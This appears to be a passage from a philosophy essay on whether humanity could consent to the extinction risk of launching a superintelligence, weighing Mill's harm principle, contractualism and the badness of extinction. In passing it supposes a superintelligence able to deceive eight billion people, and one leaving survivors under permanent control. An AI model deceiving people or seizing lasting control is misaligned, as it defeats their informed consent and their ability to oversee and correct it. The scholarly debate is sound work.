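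The result depends heavily on how quickly the cures arrive. If they took five years and his chance of dying stayed at 50% a year, he would have only a 3% chance of living to receive them. A year's delay would cut that to about 1.6%, so his complaint would be smaller than hers. A contractualist could also say that people have more reason to reject a principle that lets others endanger them than one that leaves them without a risky rescue. That reintroduces the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which is lost if we compare only their prospects.

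An account based only on each person's own chance of survival also has the problem Jones acknowledged in his models of treating a 5% chance of extinction like the certain death of a random 5% of humanity. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. That could let someone object to an outcome in which everyone dies, though it would not by itself settle how much weight the objection should have.

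*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of risky social practices should be compensated. If driving is permissible partly because its victims are promised compensation, that justification does not extend to risking extinction, since nobody would be left to keep the promise. If people's prospects are enough to justify a risk, a very small one could be permissible even to people who refuse it. Once the risk from launching a superintelligence fell below 0.07%, even the healthy 20-year-old would lose more by waiting another year than she could gain. But Bostrom notes that most deaths at her age have external causes, such as accidents, and a superintelligence that cured only diseases would do little to prevent those. Her limit would then be lower, and a developer would have to show that the launch was good for her as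 well as for the man with heart disease.

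## Would extinction be self-regarding if every living person agreed to the risk?

Most of the arguments against the gamble depend on somebody refusing it. Suppose instead that the United Nations asked everyone on Earth whether they would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for the cures, and everyone said yes. No real vote would end that way, but in this hypothetical case nobody could object that some people are endangering others against their will. If anything is still wrong with the risk, it must be for a different reason.

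If every living person could agree to risk extinction, they could also agree to end humanity in other ways. They could all decide to have no more children, so that the species died out with the last of them, or they could all agree to die tomorrow.

### What everyone might agree to

Choosing to have no children comes closest to Mill's idea of self-regarding conduct, because it wrongs nobody in the way that having a child can. Mill thought that having a child needed more justification than not having one. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he calls it a crime against a child to bring it into the world without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. He would let the state forbid couples to marry unless they could show that they had the means to support a family.

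If every couple decided not to have children, though, today's children would be affected. A girl born today would turn eighty in a world where nobody was younger than eighty, with no nurses to look after her and no farmers to feed her. She would not have agreed to that. Still, it is hard to believe that strangers owe it to her to have children so that someone can look after her in old age. She and others her age could also have children of their own until they were about forty-five. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children at all, suggests that creating a few more people might be justified for the last generation's sake.

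The gamble is harder to justify for children, because it could kill them and most are too young to consent. A 5% risk of extinction means about 120 million expected deaths among people under 18, even if every adult is willing. Parents could perhaps accept the risk on behalf of a sick child, but they would have a much weaker case for accepting it on behalf of a healthy one.

A healthy child gains nothing from an agreement to die, and no parent has the authority to make one for him. The adults would have to kill the children or leave them to starve, which would be mass murder or something very close to it, however willing the adults themselves were to die.

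Children cannot consent to the risk, so suppose everyone stopped having babies for eighteen years and voted on the gamble only once the youngest people alive had grown up. At today's rate, about 1.1 billion people would die during the wait, leaving roughly seven billion. Some of them would be too ill to understand the question. Setting them and the animals aside, suppose everyone else freely accepted the risk.

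If every living person were an adult who agreed to the risk, launching a superintelligence would still not be self-regarding in Saunders's sense, because it would directly endanger people other than those who launched it. Mill's principle would still protect the launch, because all those people had consented. Riley includes consent in his definition, so the launch would be self-regarding in his sense. On both accounts, society would have no right to stop it.

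Many people will feel that something is still badly wrong. If the gamble failed, there would be no more people, ever.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state that follows. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death without minding that they will one day not exist, or may mind both.

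According to what Torres calls the equivalence view, human extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process of going extinct is. Being extinct adds no further harm or wrong, because nobody is there to suffer from it. Torres illustrates the view with two imaginary worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the larger world and none in the smaller. On the equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and someone who caused both would have done no further wrong in the world where nobody survived.

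Torres accepts this view with some qualifications. Even on this view, a disaster that killed everyone would be about the worst that could happen. People who saw it coming might also suffer in ways that earthquake victims do not, because they could not hope that their children would rebuild.

But the view gives no grounds for objecting if everyone chooses not to have children. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, and thinks an equivalence theorist would presumably accept the result if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. Mill would also require that nobody was deceived. That would be hard to check, because a system able to persuade eight billion people of the truth could probably deceive them too.

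Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can count only the last two, because only these give a particular person grounds for complaint. On her view, extinction would not be wrong if it harmed no existing person against their will. It would therefore not be wrong in the childless world, provided the last inhabitants were content, and it would probably not be wrong if the adults who died had all willingly taken the risk.

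In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute an assumption shared by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, then even if every living person agreed to the risk of extinction, some of those it could harm would not have agreed.

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) asks a different question, which is whether it matters when humanity ends, since it will end at some point whatever anyone does. He argues that the timing makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint, one that belongs to nobody in particular. He thinks people can reasonably want humanity to continue, but for personal and local reasons. A woman may want her grandchildren to have children, for example, or hope that somebody will carry on her research. In *Human Extinction and the Value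 of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) finds Lenman's argument about the impersonal standpoint convincing.

Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons for prolonging the species will be the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He allows that there may be impartial reasons too, but expects that these will eventually favour a quicker end. Our descendants could then face a tragic choice, because what they owe to the people and projects they love would conflict with an impartial duty to let the species die out.

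If the reasons against extinction belong to living people in this way, a unanimous vote to accept the risk can overcome them. The woman who wants great-grandchildren can weigh that wish against a cure for her husband and decide to take the risk. Nobody overrides her attachment, because she has considered it herself.

### Is the loss of humanity bad in itself?

Parfit disagreed with the equivalence view. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater. With today's population, the first war would kill 8.1 billion people and the second would kill only 82 million more. But the second would also end a civilisation that is only a few thousand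 years old and might have lasted for a very long time.

Henry Sidgwick had applied the same kind of reasoning to childlessness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that celibacy might be harmless in one person, but that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He called this a crime even though it would have no victims.

Both arguments can rest on the idea that more happiness is better, whoever has it. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton describes two common objections to that idea. The first is that many people think we have reason to make existing people happier but not to create new happy people. The second is that adding up happiness gives strange answers about which futures are worth saving. Suppose a utopia would contain a billion people with 100 units of happiness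 each, while a grim, crowded future would contain a trillion people with one unit each. The grim future has ten times as much total happiness, so anyone who counted only the total would think losing it was worse than losing the utopia.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares the utilitarian answer with the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it matters for its own sake and not just for what it produces. On this view, the right response to humanity's value is to keep humanity going, which does not require creating as many happy people as possible. Similarly, someone who values the Welsh language will want it to survive without necessarily wanting eight billion people to speak it.

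This seems to me the best account of why a unanimous vote might not settle the matter. The woman who wants great-grandchildren can give up her own hopes, but if humanity matters for its own sake, neither she nor the voters as a whole are entitled to give up its value. Lenman's doubt still has some force against this account. A song can be well worth hearing even if making it twice as long would not improve it, so the fact that humanity is valuable does not quite show that it ought to last longer. Nor does it show how much risk to humanity would be too much when taking that risk might cure a billion sick people.

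### A loss that wrongs nobody

If Frick or Parfit is right, the end of humanity would be terrible even if everyone had agreed to the risk, but it does not follow that Mill's principle would let anyone prevent it by force.

The principle permits force only to prevent harm to somebody who has not consented. Saunders distinguishes harm, which sets back a person's interests, from injury, which is harm that also wrongs the person. Consent removes the wrong but not the harm. A boxer who agreed to a fight is still harmed if his nose is broken. Likewise, the willing adults would be much worse off if the gamble killed them, but they would have no complaint against the people who launched the system. Once they were dead, no one would be left for extinction to harm.

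Joel Feinberg called evils that nobody can complain of "free-floating". If a collector burns a Rembrandt he owns that no one else would ever have seen, many people would say something terrible has happened, though he has wronged nobody. Saunders notes that the harm principle rules out using force against harmless immorality, and an extinction that everyone had accepted would be much the same kind of case.

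| | Equivalence view | View that losing humanity is bad in itself | Does Mill's principle permit force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone chooses to have no children** | Nothing wrong, if the last people do not suffer | Very bad | No |
| **Willing adults lose the gamble** | Bad for those who die, but wrongs nobody | Bad for those who die, and worse because nobody is left | No |
| **A disaster kills people who refused the risk** | Terrible | Even worse | Yes |

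Even if everyone accepted the risk to their own lives, some people might still think the gamble was wrong and want to stop it by force. An old musician might be willing to face a 5% risk of death, yet hate the thought that nobody would ever play Bach again. Since she has consented to the danger to her own life, Mill's principle does not let her use force to make sure people keep playing Bach.

She can easily remedy this by refusing the risk. The launch would then endanger an unwilling person, and society could consider stopping it to protect her. Anyone who cared enough about humanity's survival could do the same, so the gap in Mill's principle matters less for the gamble than it first appears.

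She has no such remedy in the childless world. If she is young enough, she can have a child and try to persuade others to do so, but one family is not enough to prevent extinction, and any stronger measure would mean forcing people to become parents. Even someone who agreed with Sidgwick might think that saving humanity did not justify forcing them.

A critic could say that this counts against Mill, who based his principle on utility. If extinction would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness, a utilitarian ought to make an exception for it. Mill also defended liberty partly because people learn from one another's experiments in living, and no one would survive to learn from an experiment that caused extinction. These are good reasons to doubt that he would have accepted this conclusion. But an exception would give some official the power to overrule every living person for the sake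 of no one in particular, and Mill would have been reluctant to trust anyone with that power.

### Can people consent to losing everything?

Mill did place one limit on what people can bind themselves to by consent. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Society normally leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, so respect for liberty is no reason to uphold the sale. Mill says freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". Saunders compares the sale to a contradiction, in which the man appeals to his liberty in order to get rid of it.

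Mill argues that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should not be enforced because it gives up all future freedom, and he says his reasons apply well beyond slavery. Extinction would permanently end everyone's freedom, so perhaps nobody can validly consent to a risk of it.

This argument would apply to any death, since every death ends a person's freedom. If people could never consent to losing all their freedom, Mill would have to let the state stop a competent man from refusing a life-saving blood transfusion. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. If people could not consent even to the risk of such a loss, mountaineering would be ruled out too.

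The slave is still alive after the sale and may change his mind, whereas the dead have no later wishes for anyone to override. Ten years after the sale he may want to leave, and his master will need somebody to bring him back by force. Mill's rule protects him at that point. Saunders, following David Archard, observes that Mill says only that the state should not enforce the contract, not that it should prohibit it. Archard thinks refusing to enforce it is not even paternalistic, since the man can go on serving his master for as long as he likes.

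Mill doubted that people should be held to agreements after they have changed their minds, and the slavery case is the extreme example. He discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that either partner should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill found this too simple, because a man who has encouraged a woman to build her life around his promise has obligations to her, and both have obligations to any children. But he did not think these obligations required people to keep the agreement however unhappy it made them.

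A unanimous agreement to launch a superintelligence next year would therefore not bind anyone who had second thoughts before then. It would also be fragile. If each of seven billion adults independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of changing their mind on a given day, about seven would do so each day on average, and the chance that nobody did on a given day would be less than one in a thousand.

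Mill's remedy for a slavery contract is to refuse to enforce it, so a judge can decline to return a runaway slave. That remedy would be useless after the launch of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Only a ban beforehand would work, and unlike a refusal to enforce a contract, a ban would stop willing people from doing what they want.

Someone might reply that the analogy is a bad one, because people who accept a 5% risk are betting on having more freedom, and longer and healthier lives to use it in, rather than surrendering it. Mill distinguishes giving up freedom from accepting some limits on it, which he says the necessities of life constantly require.

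Agreeing to a risk of extinction is a gamble, but what happens to the losers matters here, not the odds. Suppose 95 of every 100 ticket holders in a lottery win a fortune and the other five become slaves for life. A woman may have excellent reasons to buy a ticket. If she loses, Mill would still want the courts to refuse to hand her over, because her new master would be asking them to use force against someone who wants to leave. If the losers died in their sleep instead, that reason would not apply, because there would be nobody to hand over.

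By this reasoning, the slavery argument has little bearing on extinction and more on another way AI could go wrong. A superintelligence might leave people alive but under its permanent control or that of its owner. The survivors would be in the slave's position, wanting to leave an arrangement that they or their parents had accepted. On Mill's view, even a unanimous vote would not justify holding them to it.

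Consent to extinction would also have to cover more than one's own death. A mountaineer who falls leaves behind her daughter, her friends and a club that will go on climbing without her. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value depends on others living after them. If the mountaineer accepts a 5% risk of extinction, she accepts the same risk of losing all of that and her own life at once. She can validly consent to this, but her willingness to risk her life climbing is not evidence that she has.
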